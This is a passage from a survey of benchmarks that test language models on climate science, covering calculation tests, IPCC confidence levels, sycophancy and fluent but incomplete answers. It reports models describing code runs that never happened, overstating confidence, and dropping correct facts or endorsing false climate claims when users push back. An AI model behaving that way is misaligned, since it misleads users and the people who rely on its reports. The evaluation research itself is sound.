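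GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning scored 97.6% on the benchmark, compared with 41.1% for Qwen2.5-72B, an older model. Well-posed textbook calculations are therefore close to solved, and newer models have come out since. The benchmark can still separate weak models from strong ones, but it has little room left to rank the strongest.

The selection process probably also raised the top scores. A problem with no textbook answer is left out of the benchmark if three leading models disagree about it, so some of the problems that are hardest for leading models are missing. This is difficult to avoid, because it takes an expert to tell whether such a problem is badly worded or is the kind that a test of expertise should include.

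Many of the remaining errors were failures of scientific judgement rather than arithmetic. Ran and colleagues found that strong models often recalled the right formula but used a standard method where the conditions in the problem made it invalid, sometimes despite explicit instructions.

### Questions written by a model from textbooks

*ClimaQA* tests knowledge of the physical climate more than calculation, with an emphasis on aerosols, the tiny particles suspended in air. Manivannan, Jafari and colleagues (2024) collected 18 textbooks and set five aside as the source of questions. Software picked a random 2,000-character passage and retrieved related ones, and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a question and answer from them. It then produced harder versions, some requiring reasoning and others posing a hypothetical scenario.

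The questions come in three formats: multiple choice, a free-text answer of up to two sentences, and a sentence with a missing scientific term. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the multiple-choice questions but got about a quarter of them wrong even when it had the source passages, often because the question or the official answer was scientifically inaccurate. Climate scientists checked the questions that passed an automatic screening and chose which term to remove from each fill-in-the-blank sentence.

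This produced ClimaQA-Gold, with 566 questions. Manivannan and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini on the scientists' decisions and used it to filter a further set, ClimaQA-Silver, with 3,000 questions that no expert had checked individually. Liu and colleagues compared 3,083 ClimaQA questions with users' needs, a total that matches a different release with 540 Gold and 2,543 Silver questions.

Some questions require little climate knowledge. One asks what matters when collecting data to calibrate an instrument, and the right answer is to keep the setup and procedure consistent. The wrong options include changing the location frequently and using a different solution source for each dataset. Most people who have never seen the instrument would get this right, so the chance of guessing correctly is well above the 25% expected from picking at random.

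Free-text answers are harder to score automatically. Two of ClimaQA's three measures, BLEU and BERTScore, compare the wording or meaning of an answer with the reference. Both slightly favoured GPT-3.5-turbo, which had written the references. For the third measure, factual accuracy, GPT-4o-mini labels the answer as supporting or refuting the reference, and the score reflects its confidence in that label. This method was right 81% of the time on a separate set of climate claims, but neither label fits an answer that is vague or irrelevant.

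For missing terms, the benchmark reports exact matches and a similarity score that gives credit for near-synonyms, such as "freezing temperature" for "freezing point". Software converts the completed phrase and the reference phrase into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how similar the lists are. Identical phrases score 1. The two phrases share most of their words, so wrong answers also score well. Mistral 7B, a small model, found the exact term only 17.5% of the time but had a similarity score of 0.74. GPT-4o found it 53.1% of the time and had a similarity score of 0.88.

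Mistral 7B's score on multiple-choice questions rose from 67.8% to 89.0% when it could retrieve passages from the five textbooks the questions were based on. Passages from the other 13 books didn't help. With the five source textbooks, Mistral 7B did better than GPT-4o without them, which scored 85.7%. A model that had memorised those five could therefore look much more expert than one that had learned the same science elsewhere. The Gold and Silver questions are also public, so later models may have seen them in training.

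AtmosSci-Bench has some protection against memorized answers because its templates can generate questions with new numbers at any time. ClimaQA lacks this protection because rewording a question, such as why rain removes more particles from polluted air, doesn't change its answer.

### Recalling temperatures around the world

Researchers can generate thousands of questions with known answers from climate records instead of writing each one by hand. Kuznetsov and colleagues also asked models for the average July temperature from 1991 to 2020 at 15,395 points on land. Each prompt gave the coordinates and, where available, the country, region and nearest city. The models had no access to search or data and answered each question ten times. The researchers then compared the mean answer with ERA5.

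The study measures accuracy by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. If nine answers are off by 1°C and one is off by 10°C, the root-mean-square error is 3.3°C, while the average error is 1.9°C.

GPT-5 did best, with an error of 3.49°C, and most models had errors between 3 and 6°C. ClimateGPT-70B, a model trained specifically on climate text, did worst at 10.20°C. Models named ClimateGPT also scored between 0.8% and 3.1% on AtmosCoder-Bench. Ran and colleagues attribute these low scores largely to the weak general models underneath, and more training on climate text doesn't make up for that weakness.

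GPT-5's error was much larger in the mountains than in the lowlands, which the global figure doesn't show. The error was 1.93°C at points below 500 m, which make up about 60% of all points, and more than 11°C at those above 2,500 m. About a tenth of the points are above 1,500 m, but they account for roughly two-thirds of GPT-5's total squared error. Its answers for high places were mostly much too warm.

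Kuznetsov and colleagues take this as evidence that models have trouble with the relationship between temperature and altitude. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it named the nearest city but didn't give the altitude, and mountain towns tend to be in valleys. Air typically cools by about 6.5°C per kilometre of height, so a correct temperature for a town 1,000 m below the surrounding terrain would be counted as an error of about 6.5°C.

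When the researchers gave the models coordinates without place names, errors rose by 27% on average, and GPT-5-mini's rose from 3.68 to 5.57°C. This suggests that the models were partly recalling what people write about places rather than working out a temperature from latitude and terrain. The averages count every grid point equally, which gives northern regions more influence than their size justifies, because a one-degree cell at 60° north covers half the area of one at the equator.

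A scientist who needed these temperatures would look them up, so the test is weak evidence of how well a model would do the job with access to data. It is more useful as a warning about chatbots that answer from memory. Its method also works for any variable with a good global record, and using new variables would make it harder to prepare models for the test.

### A right number from wrong physics

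An answer key can't show how a model reached its answer. In the invented wind problem, a model could give the wrong wind direction, straight from high to low pressure, and still calculate the correct speed of 10.8 m/s. It would get full marks despite an error that would ruin a forecast of where smoke or rain is heading.

A model's description of its own work can also be wrong. Ran and colleagues found recorded solutions in AtmosSci-Bench that describe running code when no code appears to have run. In another benchmark, GPT-4o's answer described a step-by-step derivation of a numerical method's accuracy, but the result came from a rule of thumb. Requiring models to write a program makes such descriptions easier to check. In AtmosCoder-Bench, invented calculations were rare and occurred only in smaller models.

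Code also makes models finish calculations they might otherwise cut short. For instance, finding a particle's size from its motion through air requires a correction that depends on that size, so the calculation has to repeat until the result settles. Models answering in prose often stopped after one round or just stated that repetition was necessary, whereas their programs could carry it out in full. The score still depends only on the final number, so someone would have to read the code to find out whether the physics was right.

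ClimaBench, the benchmark in *Unfolding the Interdisciplinary Complexities of Climate Science*, came out in August 2026 with a language model called Fuxi-Climate. It shares its name with an unrelated benchmark of research tasks from ClimAgent. Of the 7,777 tasks that accompany Fuxi-Climate, 925 are reasoning questions. The reasoning and the final answer are marked separately, and each receives 0 points for a serious departure from the reference, 1 for a relevant but incomplete response, and 2 for essentially the same content or an equally complete answer. The response in the wind example could therefore receive 2 points for the speed and 0 for the explanation.

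ClimaBench also gives partial credit on questions with several correct options. It divides the number of options in both the model's answer and the answer key by the number in either. If A and C are correct, choosing only A earns 1/2, and choosing A, B and C earns 2/3. Choosing every option therefore always earns some credit, but not much when few of the options are correct.

Fuxi-Climate scored 82.8% on ClimaBench's general tasks and 78.1% on its specialised ones, ahead of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and the model it was built on. These models are old for a benchmark from August 2026, so the comparison doesn't show how Fuxi-Climate would perform against the best current models. The same team built both Fuxi-Climate and ClimaBench. The benchmark draws on textbooks, public question sets and the websites of international climate organisations, and the model's training text includes books and web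 pages of the same kind, so some overlap is likely.

Separate marks for reasoning are still worth having, but they lose some of the advantage of a calculable answer. A program can check whether 10.8 is within 5% of the key, but a grader has to understand why the wind blows along the lines of equal pressure to judge whether an explanation of it is sound.

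## Whether models state certainty correctly and keep to it

Climate findings usually come with a statement of how certain they are. A model can get the numbers and physics right but still misreport a finding by presenting a tentative result as settled or a settled one as doubtful. It can also state a finding correctly and then abandon it when the user objects.

### How the IPCC expresses certainty

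IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate the agreement across the evidence and among experts as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they derive a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Robust evidence with high agreement gives the highest confidence, and limited evidence with low agreement gives the lowest. There is no formula for the cases in between, so the authors have to settle them by discussion. Sometimes they report only the two ratings, for example "limited evidence, high agreement".

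When the authors can also estimate the probability of an outcome, they use fixed terms for it:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

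Confidence describes how solid the basis for a finding is, while likelihood describes the chance of an outcome. For example, anyone can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Similarly, in its sixth assessment, the IPCC has high confidence that unlikely but very damaging outcomes become more probable as the world warms. *CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) reproduces this example alongside the two scales.

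The IPCC uses both scales in its assessment of climate sensitivity, the long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Its best estimate is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, which leaves up to a 34% chance that the true value lies outside that range. The very likely range is 2 to 5°C, but the IPCC has high confidence in the lower end and only medium confidence in the upper one.

Qualifications about certainty are easy to lose. *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?* (Lu, 2025) quotes an IPCC conclusion about aerosols in ice cores. The IPCC has high confidence that ice cores influenced by emissions from the northern mid-latitudes show aerosols increasing from 1700 until the last quarter of the twentieth century, then decreasing. It has low confidence in observations of systematic changes in other parts of the world.

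A model might paraphrase this as "Ice cores show that aerosols in the atmosphere increased from 1700 until the late twentieth century and have decreased since." Everything in the paraphrase comes from the original, and it reads better, but it leaves out the region and the half stated with low confidence. Most readers would therefore take it for a well-established global trend. Adding that other regions saw no change would make it worse, because low confidence here means the observations are too weak to show a trend either way. A grader who checked only the dates and the direction of the trend would find nothing wrong with the paraphrase.

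Human writers also shift findings when they retell them. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, compared about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from the six IPCC assessments and ten major US and UK news outlets. At both stages of retelling they studied, claims moved towards the severe end of the source but stayed within the IPCC's accepted ranges. Writers did this mainly by emphasising the larger numbers in a range, and less by dropping the uncertainty. For example, a writer might say that doubling carbon dioxide could cause "up to 5°C" of warming. Language models scored the claims, so any bias in their severity scores could have affected the result.

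### Guessing the IPCC's confidence levels

ClimateX tests whether models can identify how confident the IPCC is in its findings. Lacombe and colleagues collected 8,094 sentences from the sixth assessment, each ending with a confidence level. They removed the level from 300 of these sentences (50 low confidence, 100 medium, 100 high and 50 very high) and asked models to supply it. They ran the experiments in June 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 and Cohere's Command-XL.

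GPT-4 chose the right level of certainty for 44% of the sentences, or 47% when the prompt included four solved examples. Three college-educated volunteers who were not scientists got 36%, only three points more than answering "medium" every time would have scored.

Lacombe and colleagues also converted the levels to numbers, from 0 for low to 3 for very high, and averaged the answers for each group of sentences. The models' figures here are for prompts with examples:

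| IPCC's level | GPT-4 | Command-XL | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0) | 1.06 | 1.82 | 1.46 |
| Medium (1) | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| High (2) | 1.88 | 2.36 | 1.89 |
| Very high (3) | 1.98 | 2.55 | 1.88 |

The researchers conclude that all the models overstate confidence in low- and medium-confidence findings. Command-XL was clearly overconfident overall, but GPT-4 also rated the very-high-confidence sentences a full level too low, and its average over all 300 sentences was 1.60, close to the true average of 1.50. Mistakes about sentences at either end of the scale can only be toward the middle, so GPT-4's main problem was that it could not tell the levels apart. This still matters to readers, because it recognised only 5 of the 50 low-confidence sentences as low.

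The volunteers did worse on these sentences than GPT-4. Their averages for low and medium confidence, 1.46 and 1.50, are almost the same, and random guessing would average 1.5 at every confidence level. Three people are a very small sample, but if other non-specialist graders are like them, those graders would not notice an answer that turned a low-confidence finding into a medium-confidence one.

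ClimateX partly measures memory. Models were up to twice as good at separating the confidence levels on the physical-science volume, which came out before GPT-3.5-turbo's training data ended, as on the two later volumes. Lacombe and colleagues consider this strong evidence of recall, though they note that the volumes also cover different subjects. The test also gives each sentence without the evidence behind it, so even a climate scientist would sometimes have to guess. The researchers did not test any scientists, so it is hard to say how bad 47% is.

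### Judging the evidence itself

Lu's study comes closer to what IPCC authors do, because it gives the models the evidence. A program searched the sixth assessment for sections ending in a concluding paragraph with a phrase such as "in summary", and paired each conclusion with the paragraphs before it. Where a conclusion contained several confidence levels, as in the ice-core example, Lu split it. This produced 612 examples with low, medium or high confidence. On average, the evidence is about 27 times as long as the conclusion.

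The models had to choose the missing confidence level. In a control condition, the prompt contained the conclusion and its section name but no evidence. About 55% of the examples are high confidence, so a model would score that much by always answering "high".

| Model | With evidence | Without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66% | 57% |
| o3-mini | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 41% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, and GPT-4o is a general one. The best reasoning model beat GPT-4o by 8 percentage points, a gap that is probably not due to chance with 612 examples. But it was only 11 points better than always answering "high".

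Accuracy somewhat understates the models' performance here because it gives no extra credit for identifying the rarer levels. Lu's preferred measure, macro-F1, weights performance on the three levels equally. Always answering "high" scores 0.24, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.65 with evidence and 0.54 without.

Lu concludes from the drop without evidence that the models were mostly weighing the evidence rather than reciting a memorised report. But the evidence may also have helped them recall the report, since all three models had training data from after the sixth assessment came out, and several paragraphs of the original text are a much stronger cue to memory than a section title. Lu accepts that the study can't rule out memorisation. The evidence paragraphs are also IPCC authors' summaries, with remarks such as "some studies find", so experts had already done much of the weighing. Starting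 from the original papers would be considerably harder.

Lu then had the models write the concluding summary themselves, including its confidence levels. Their summaries shared few words with the experts'. On ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.22 and the other two models scored 0.14. Lu concludes that the models' summaries are much worse than the experts'. Low overlap is weak evidence for this, since two good summaries can use different words.

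The automated judge, GPT-4o, gave the models' summaries average scores between 4.87 and 4.98 out of 5 for appropriate confidence levels. Yet when the same models had to choose a confidence level for a finished conclusion, given the same kind of evidence, they disagreed with the IPCC at least a third of the time. The judge probably could not detect errors of certainty, or gave high marks to any summary that used the right vocabulary, though the tasks are not identical and the summaries may have been better calibrated.

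### Overstated confidence and outdated answer keys

Tenzin Tamang and Ruilin Zheng asked models from OpenAI's GPT family how confident they were in each of a set of statements about climate impacts from the IPCC's 2023 Synthesis Report (*When AI Sees Hotter*, Public Understanding of Science, 2025). Tamang's summary, *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts*, reports that the models generally expressed more confidence than the IPCC had. The gap widened when the prompt told them to answer as a climate scientist.

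Some later accounts misstate this finding. *EcoEval*, by Lechtenbörger, Pataranutaporn and Maes, cites it as evidence that models overestimate climate damages compared with IPCC projections, and Tamang also describes it as a tendency to overestimate impacts. But the models rated their confidence in statements that the IPCC had written, and a model can be too sure of a projection without projecting more damage than the IPCC does.

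The role that a prompt gives a model can affect benchmark results. ClimateX's prompt opened by calling the model "a knowledgeable climate science assistant", which may have had some of the same effect. The models tested almost never said that they didn't know, and Lacombe and colleagues suspect that this wording contributed.

Whether IPCC labels are a fair answer key depends on what the models were asked. ClimateX asked what level of confidence climate scientists had assigned to a sentence, so the IPCC's label is correct by definition, however old it is. Lu's key is also fair, because the models judged the same evidence that the IPCC authors describe. Tamang and Zheng asked for the models' own confidence. By 2025 a model could have learned from research published after the IPCC authors finished their work, so a rating higher than the IPCC's might be correct.

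Skeptical Science's *Fact brief* notes that sea-level projections in earlier IPCC reports turned out to be too low, and that the reports often understate high-end risk, though their mid-range forecasts have been very accurate. A model that had followed the newer research on ice sheets would have been right to disagree with the earlier reports.

But new evidence can't explain why the scientist role raised the ratings, because both conditions used the same models with the same knowledge, so the role effect is the more secure half of the finding. For questions about what is known today, a benchmark could have domain experts mark the IPCC labels that newer research has made outdated and leave those findings out. It could also give partial credit for a neighbouring level, since answering "medium" when the label is "high" is a much smaller error than answering "low" when it is "very high", and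 careful experts might themselves disagree by one level.

### Confident answers about climate policy

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*. The researchers tested up to 33 models on nine datasets, two of which they had developed for the study (Kitson, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, 2026). Models answered about 90% of neutral questions correctly. The best models scored 88% to 96% on textbook-style questions (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026), but the best scored only 71% to 77% when they had to decide whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim.

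Models did far worse on questions about policies that interact. The researchers asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. They took the correct answers from En-ROADS, a simulator that calculates how policies change emissions, energy use and warming. For example, a tax on coal and a subsidy for renewable energy both reduce coal burning, so each may leave less for the other to do. Models averaged 33.8%, about the same as the 33.3% expected from random guessing.

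For single policies, the best models got up to 94.5% right, according to InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026). The contrast with the 33.8% result is a little exaggerated, because 33.8% is an average over all the models and 94.5% is a best score.

A score at chance also doesn't prove that the models were guessing. If the three answers were equally common, a model that added up the two effects and always answered "the same" would also score 33%. That model would be missing one idea about how policies overlap, which is easier to fix than a general inability to reason about policy. The correct answers also depend on En-ROADS and on how small a difference counts as "the same". En-ROADS is a reasonable reference for what follows from its own assumptions, but other energy models might give different answers for some pairs of policies.

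These gaps are a problem for users because a model can sound as sure about interacting policies as it does about basic physics. Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, told UN News that models often "sound really authoritative". Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, reports that climate scientists judged some of the models' open-ended explanations comparable to PhD-level work. A user who has read a few such explanations has good reason to trust the model and no easy way to tell when it can't answer the next question.

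Accuracy also varies by language. Five models tested in 13 languages averaged 88.6% in English but 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. The error rate was about 11% in English and 22% in Swahili, so users who rely on English test results would overestimate the accuracy of Swahili answers.

### Answers that change when users object

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. To test for it, the UNESCO and UCL researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models. They began with simple disagreement, then claimed to be experts, then presented fabricated evidence. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Every model gave way at some point, and some eventually endorsed false claims, including that carbon dioxide is not the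 main driver of climate change.

About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection. Kitson writes that eight in ten models changed their responses, which is a different claim. The fall in accuracy implies that models kept between 60% and 70% of their correct answers to the end, and dropped between a quarter and a third at the first objection. That is still a poor result for established science, and a user who only says "I don't think that's right" has given the model no reason to change its answer.

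The mild objection always came first, so it changed the answers that were easiest to change and left the harder ones for the later challenges. The figure of eight in ten therefore doesn't show that mild disagreement works better than fabricated evidence. To compare types of pressure, researchers have to apply each one to answers that haven't been challenged yet.

*EcoEval*, from a 2025 workshop, tests whether models change a numerical answer when the user states a wrong one. Lechtenbörger and colleagues asked models a factual question about climate, then asked it again while stating a belief in a wrong figure. The models moved towards the user's figure in 11% of cases when it was −0.5 times the correct one, 32% when it was half and 19% when it was double. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which was also one of the models under test, judged the answers.

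The researchers conclude that models are more likely to agree with an error when it is numerically plausible. This may also explain why models agreed more often with half the correct value than with double it, since doubling a percentage, unlike halving it, often gives an impossible figure. When asked how much of the heat that the planet gained between 1971 and 2010 went into the oceans, Meta's Llama 4 Scout correctly said about 93%. The user replied that the correct answer was 180, which is impossible for a percentage of a total, but the model still produced meaningless arithmetic and agreed that 180% seemed correct.

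In these two-turn conversations, a bare denial changed 15 of 180 answers, or 8%, while naming a wrong number changed 41, or 23%. The content of the objection also mattered in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of five models that work with images as well as text. A plain wrong statement swayed those models more than a claim of authority did.

In EcoEval, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1-nano gave in to false information in more than half of cases, while xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely did. The question format also mattered. On 20 simple questions with two possible answers, every model scored at least 90% whether or not the user stated a false belief. Claude 4 Sonnet got one more question right when the user did, which may be chance. Asked neutrally, it wrongly said that deforestation does not cause more emissions than passenger vehicles, but when a user asserted that cars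 were far worse, it disagreed and answered correctly.

A user can change a chatbot's answer without objecting to it. The Nerve describes an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, whose researchers introduced themselves to chatbots as one of two invented people. "April Peters" liked scientists and believed Covid-19 was real. "Harry Smith" distrusted scientists and vaccines, and the chatbots gave him climate denial to match. A benchmark that sends each question without information about the user would miss this effect.

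Models tend to agree with users partly because of how graders judge their answers. Developers train models on people's judgements of which answers are better, and *FIGS* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that both people and the automated systems that imitate their preferences reward agreement. The tendency extends well beyond science. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. A grader who knows the subject can at least recognise when an agreeable answer is false.

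### When a model should change its answer

A test that challenges only correct answers would give a perfect score to a model that never changed its answers. Such a model would be a bad scientific assistant, because users are sometimes right, and on climate questions they are often right about a detail the model has missed.

One EcoEval question shows how close a false objection can be to a reasonable one. It asked for the average concentration of carbon dioxide in 2024. Grok 4 answered 422 parts per million for the global average and added that the value at Mauna Loa was about 424. It then correctly rejected the user's claim of 843.5. But a user who had objected that the figure was 424 would have been quoting a real measurement from a different place, and the best response would have explained both numbers. Similarly, a model that says substantial warming will still occur even if emissions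 stop should change its answer when a user cites the newer research.

A better test would therefore include wrong answers with valid corrections as well as right answers with invalid ones. Suppose a model accepts 90% of valid corrections and 30% of invalid ones. The difference, 60 percentage points, measures how well it tells them apart. A model that accepts every correction scores zero, and so does one that accepts none. *FIGS* describes a test, SycoBench-600, that reports a measure of this kind, called correction selectivity, along with how often models give in.

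*FIGS* also distinguishes acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim. A model can tell a worried farmer that several cold winters in a row make warming hard to believe, then explain why those winters don't refute it. A judge that checks only for agreement might mark this answer as sycophantic, even though a good adviser would respond the same way.

The evidence needed to change a model's answer should also depend on how certain the finding is. Nobody should be able to talk a model out of carbon dioxide's role in warming, which rests on many independent lines of evidence. But a single good new study might reasonably change its answer about long-term trends in tropical cyclones, where the IPCC has low confidence. Researchers could test this by challenging findings at each IPCC confidence level in the same ways. A well-calibrated model would keep its answers on high-confidence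 findings and change its answers more readily as confidence fell, but it would still ask to see any study cited.

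## Why a fluent answer can be scientifically weak

A model can report a finding with the right confidence, keep to it under pressure and still give a poor answer because it leaves out most of what the question required. Such an answer may read very well, and every sentence in it may be true. In autumn 2023, Bulian and colleagues studied this by having people mark the language and content of each answer separately. The scores are out of date, but the study still shows how good writing can hide thin content.

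### Marking language and content separately

A third of the 300 questions were popular US Google searches about climate from 2020 to 2022, a third were myths from the website Skeptical Science reworded as questions, and GPT-4 generated the rest from Wikipedia paragraphs. Seven models answered all of them: GPT-4, ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5), three versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, Google's PaLM 2 and the open model Falcon-180B. Each was told to answer in a paragraph of three to four sentences.

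Three people graded each answer, from a pool of 32 who had passed an entry test. All had at least an undergraduate degree involving climate or environmental work, but it could be in a social science. The study did not require research training, so most graders were probably not specialists. They could look up a point briefly, but the instructions discouraged research.

For each answer, raters said how far they agreed with eight statements, from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). Four statements were about presentational quality:

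- style: the answer suits a general audience and is neither too long nor too short
- clarity: it is easy to understand
- correctness: the grammar, spelling and punctuation are right
- tone: it is neutral and doesn't try to persuade

The other four were about epistemological quality, which is how well the answer conveys the science:

- accuracy: it is right and doesn't take findings out of context
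- specificity: it keeps to the question and isn't vague
- completeness: it covers everything the question asks for
- uncertainty: it conveys how sure scientists are, where that matters

| | ChatGPT | Falcon-180B | GPT-4 | GPT-4, follow-up | GPT-4, follow-up, criteria in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 4.54 | 4.36 | 4.35 | 4.33 | 4.10 |
| Clarity | 4.56 | 4.39 | 4.34 | 4.34 | 4.24 |
| Correctness | 4.58 | 4.41 | 4.38 | 4.43 | 4.29 |
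| Tone | 3.06 | 3.37 | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.59 |
| Accuracy | 3.48 | 3.81 | 3.67 | 3.77 | 3.92 |
| Specificity | 2.71 | 3.15 | 3.13 | 3.29 | 3.46 |
| Completeness | 2.26 | 2.73 | 2.61 | 2.72 | 2.97 |
| Uncertainty | 2.05 | 2.55 | 2.21 | 2.73 | 2.92 |

In the November 2023 follow-up, GPT-4 scored 4.34 for clarity but only 2.72 for completeness and 2.73 for uncertainty. A score of 3 is neutral, so on average raters disagreed that its answers were complete.

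ChatGPT scored highest of the seven models for style, clarity and linguistic correctness. But it came fifth for accuracy, sixth for specificity, and last for both completeness and conveying uncertainty.

Most of the faults were omissions. Raters called GPT-4's answers incorrect in about 4% of ratings, but said they lacked detail in 61% and failed to state the degree of certainty in 77%. The figures for ChatGPT were 3%, 80% and 88%. ChatGPT's answers were vaguer than GPT-4's but no more often incorrect, perhaps because vague answers contain fewer specific claims that a grader could mark wrong.

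The size of the gap between language and content is less certain. The raters saw critiques written by GPT-4, and other raters who had never seen such critiques gave GPT-4's answers much higher marks for content. Some marks for tone are also questionable. When asked whether volcanoes emit more carbon dioxide than people, one model correctly answered no and added that human emissions are the main driver of climate change. Raters gave the answer 2.0 for tone and called it biased. The added remark was unnecessary, but few climate scientists would call it biased.

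In the follow-up, Bulian and colleagues also described the criteria in the prompt. All four content scores rose, by 0.15 to 0.25 points, and so did tone. Style, clarity and correctness fell by 0.10 to 0.23, even though the new prompt asked for clear, concise writing. The researchers see this as further evidence of an intrinsic trade-off between the two kinds of quality. That may be true of GPT-4, but Falcon scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on all eight measures in the main study, so better content doesn't have to make an answer less clear.

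### The ice-age answer

Bulian and colleagues give one answer as an example of how models commonly argue. It responds to the question "Are we heading towards an ice age?" in four sentences and 95 words.

The answer opens with "No, we are not heading towards an ice age," which is correct, and a reader who wanted only a yes or no could stop there.

The answer's next sentence cites the scientific consensus that people are warming the planet at an unprecedented rate. Warming is relevant, but the sentence doesn't include a figure, a dataset, or the period over which the rate is unprecedented.

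The 25-word third sentence, about a quarter of the answer, lists heatwaves, rising seas and changing rainfall. These are real effects of warming, but they don't help explain whether an ice age is coming.

Only the last sentence makes an argument, contrasting the current rapid warming with the natural processes behind past ice ages, which take thousands of years. But it doesn't name those processes, so the reader can't tell whether they are already under way.

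Bulian and colleagues suggest that an expert might instead cite temperature trends on land, in the atmosphere and in the ocean, from several sources. A specialist in past climates would also explain what starts an ice age. Such an answer might read:

"No. Ice ages begin when slow changes in the Earth's orbit weaken summer sunshine in the far north, so winter snow survives and builds up. A new ice age is virtually certain not to begin in the next 1,000 years, and climate models show none for 50,000 years if carbon dioxide stays above 300 parts per million. It is now above 420, and temperatures are rising on land, in the ocean and in the lower atmosphere."

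This version is 18 words shorter than the model's answer. Its two statements about the future come from the IPCC's fifth assessment, and only two words were needed to state the certainty of the first. A grader who had never heard of the orbital cycles would have no reason to notice that the model's answer omits them, and might well prefer that answer for its familiar examples.

Bulian and colleagues also criticise the appeal to consensus, which they found fairly often, and cite research suggesting that it can be surprisingly ineffective. But their rating form lists failing to mention scientific agreement as a possible fault. Consensus is useful information for a reader who can't weigh the evidence. The ice-age answer relies on consensus and gives almost no evidence.

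### Does a short answer have to be incomplete?

Bulian and colleagues accept that an answer limited to three to four sentences may be harder to make comprehensive than accurate. Low completeness scores could therefore reflect this limit as much as the models.

The limit doesn't explain the differences between models, though. ChatGPT and Falcon both wrote about 84 words per answer, but Falcon scored 2.73 for completeness and ChatGPT 2.26. GPT-4's score also rose under the same limit when the prompt named the criteria.

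*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a more recent comparison in which six automated judges used rubrics to mark six sets of answers. On any one question, longer answers tended to score higher. But the three sets that averaged about 230 characters per answer had almost the same average score as the three that averaged about 520 (0.875 and 0.868). Scores among the short sets alone ranged from 0.790 to 0.934. The judges rewarded answers for covering the rubric, which some writers did in far fewer words. However, answers of 230 characters suit narrow questions, and many climate questions are broad.

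The length limit probably still lowered the scores in the climate study, since no model reached 3 for completeness. Bulian and colleagues did not test longer answers, so the size of the effect is unknown. The limit is a less convincing explanation for the low uncertainty scores, because a word such as "likely" takes up almost no space. Some of those scores may be too harsh, because questions such as whether volcanoes emit more carbon dioxide than people involve little uncertainty.

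### What a citation check can't find

One way to try to see past an answer's prose is to check whether sources support it. Researchers call this attribution, which is unrelated to the attribution of extreme weather. Bulian and colleagues had GPT-4 pick out one to three key statements from each of its answers, find a relevant Wikipedia article and choose the three best paragraphs for each statement. Raters then judged whether the paragraphs supported the statement. The paragraphs fully supported 16 of the 230 answers, partly supported 90 and did not support 124.

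The researchers then compared these results with the marks for content, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.03 for accuracy, −0.06 for specificity, −0.02 for completeness and 0.002 for uncertainty, so answers with more support did not tend to score higher or lower on any of the four.

A citation check can't detect missing claims because it only examines the claims an answer makes. Suppose an answer makes four claims and a source supports three of them. Deleting the fourth raises the share of supported claims from 75% to 100%, but makes the answer worse if that claim was true and important. One fully supported answer dated public awareness of carbon dioxide's effects to the late twentieth century and described the founding of the IPCC, but gave no evidence of what the public knew, such as an opinion survey. Raters gave it 1.6 for completeness.

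The near-zero correlation with accuracy is more surprising, because unsupported claims should be wrong more often. The most likely explanation is that the search did not always find support for correct claims. When asked whether a natural cycle in the Pacific Ocean causes global warming, GPT-4 correctly answered no and explained why, but the paragraphs it found did not support its key statements. The result is therefore better evidence about this way of finding sources than about citations that a careful writer supplies.

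Another unsupported answer shows what the raters could miss. The question, based on a myth, was whether climate sensitivity is so low that it can be ignored. GPT-4 replied that it can't be ignored "even if it is low", because small temperature increases can have serious effects. Raters gave this answer an average of 4.7 for accuracy. But climate sensitivity isn't low, and GPT-4 neither challenged the premise nor gave the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C. It also listed hurricanes among the events that warming can make more frequent, whereas the IPCC expects their total number to stay about the same or fall while a larger share become intense. People need no training to spot some faults, such as another model's claim that plants shelter animals that help to create cooling breezes, but a missing number or a slightly wrong statement about hurricanes is much harder to notice.

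### Judging by signs of knowledge

Readers who can't check an answer have to judge it by things that usually go with knowledge, such as precise detail, orderly structure and a confident tone. This is sensible when the writer is a person, because someone who can discuss orbital cycles at length has usually studied them. Collins, Grote and colleagues argue in *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) that people treat fluency as a sign of expertise because they have few other reliable signs. Fluency is a poor sign of expertise in language models, since they write equally well about things they get wrong.

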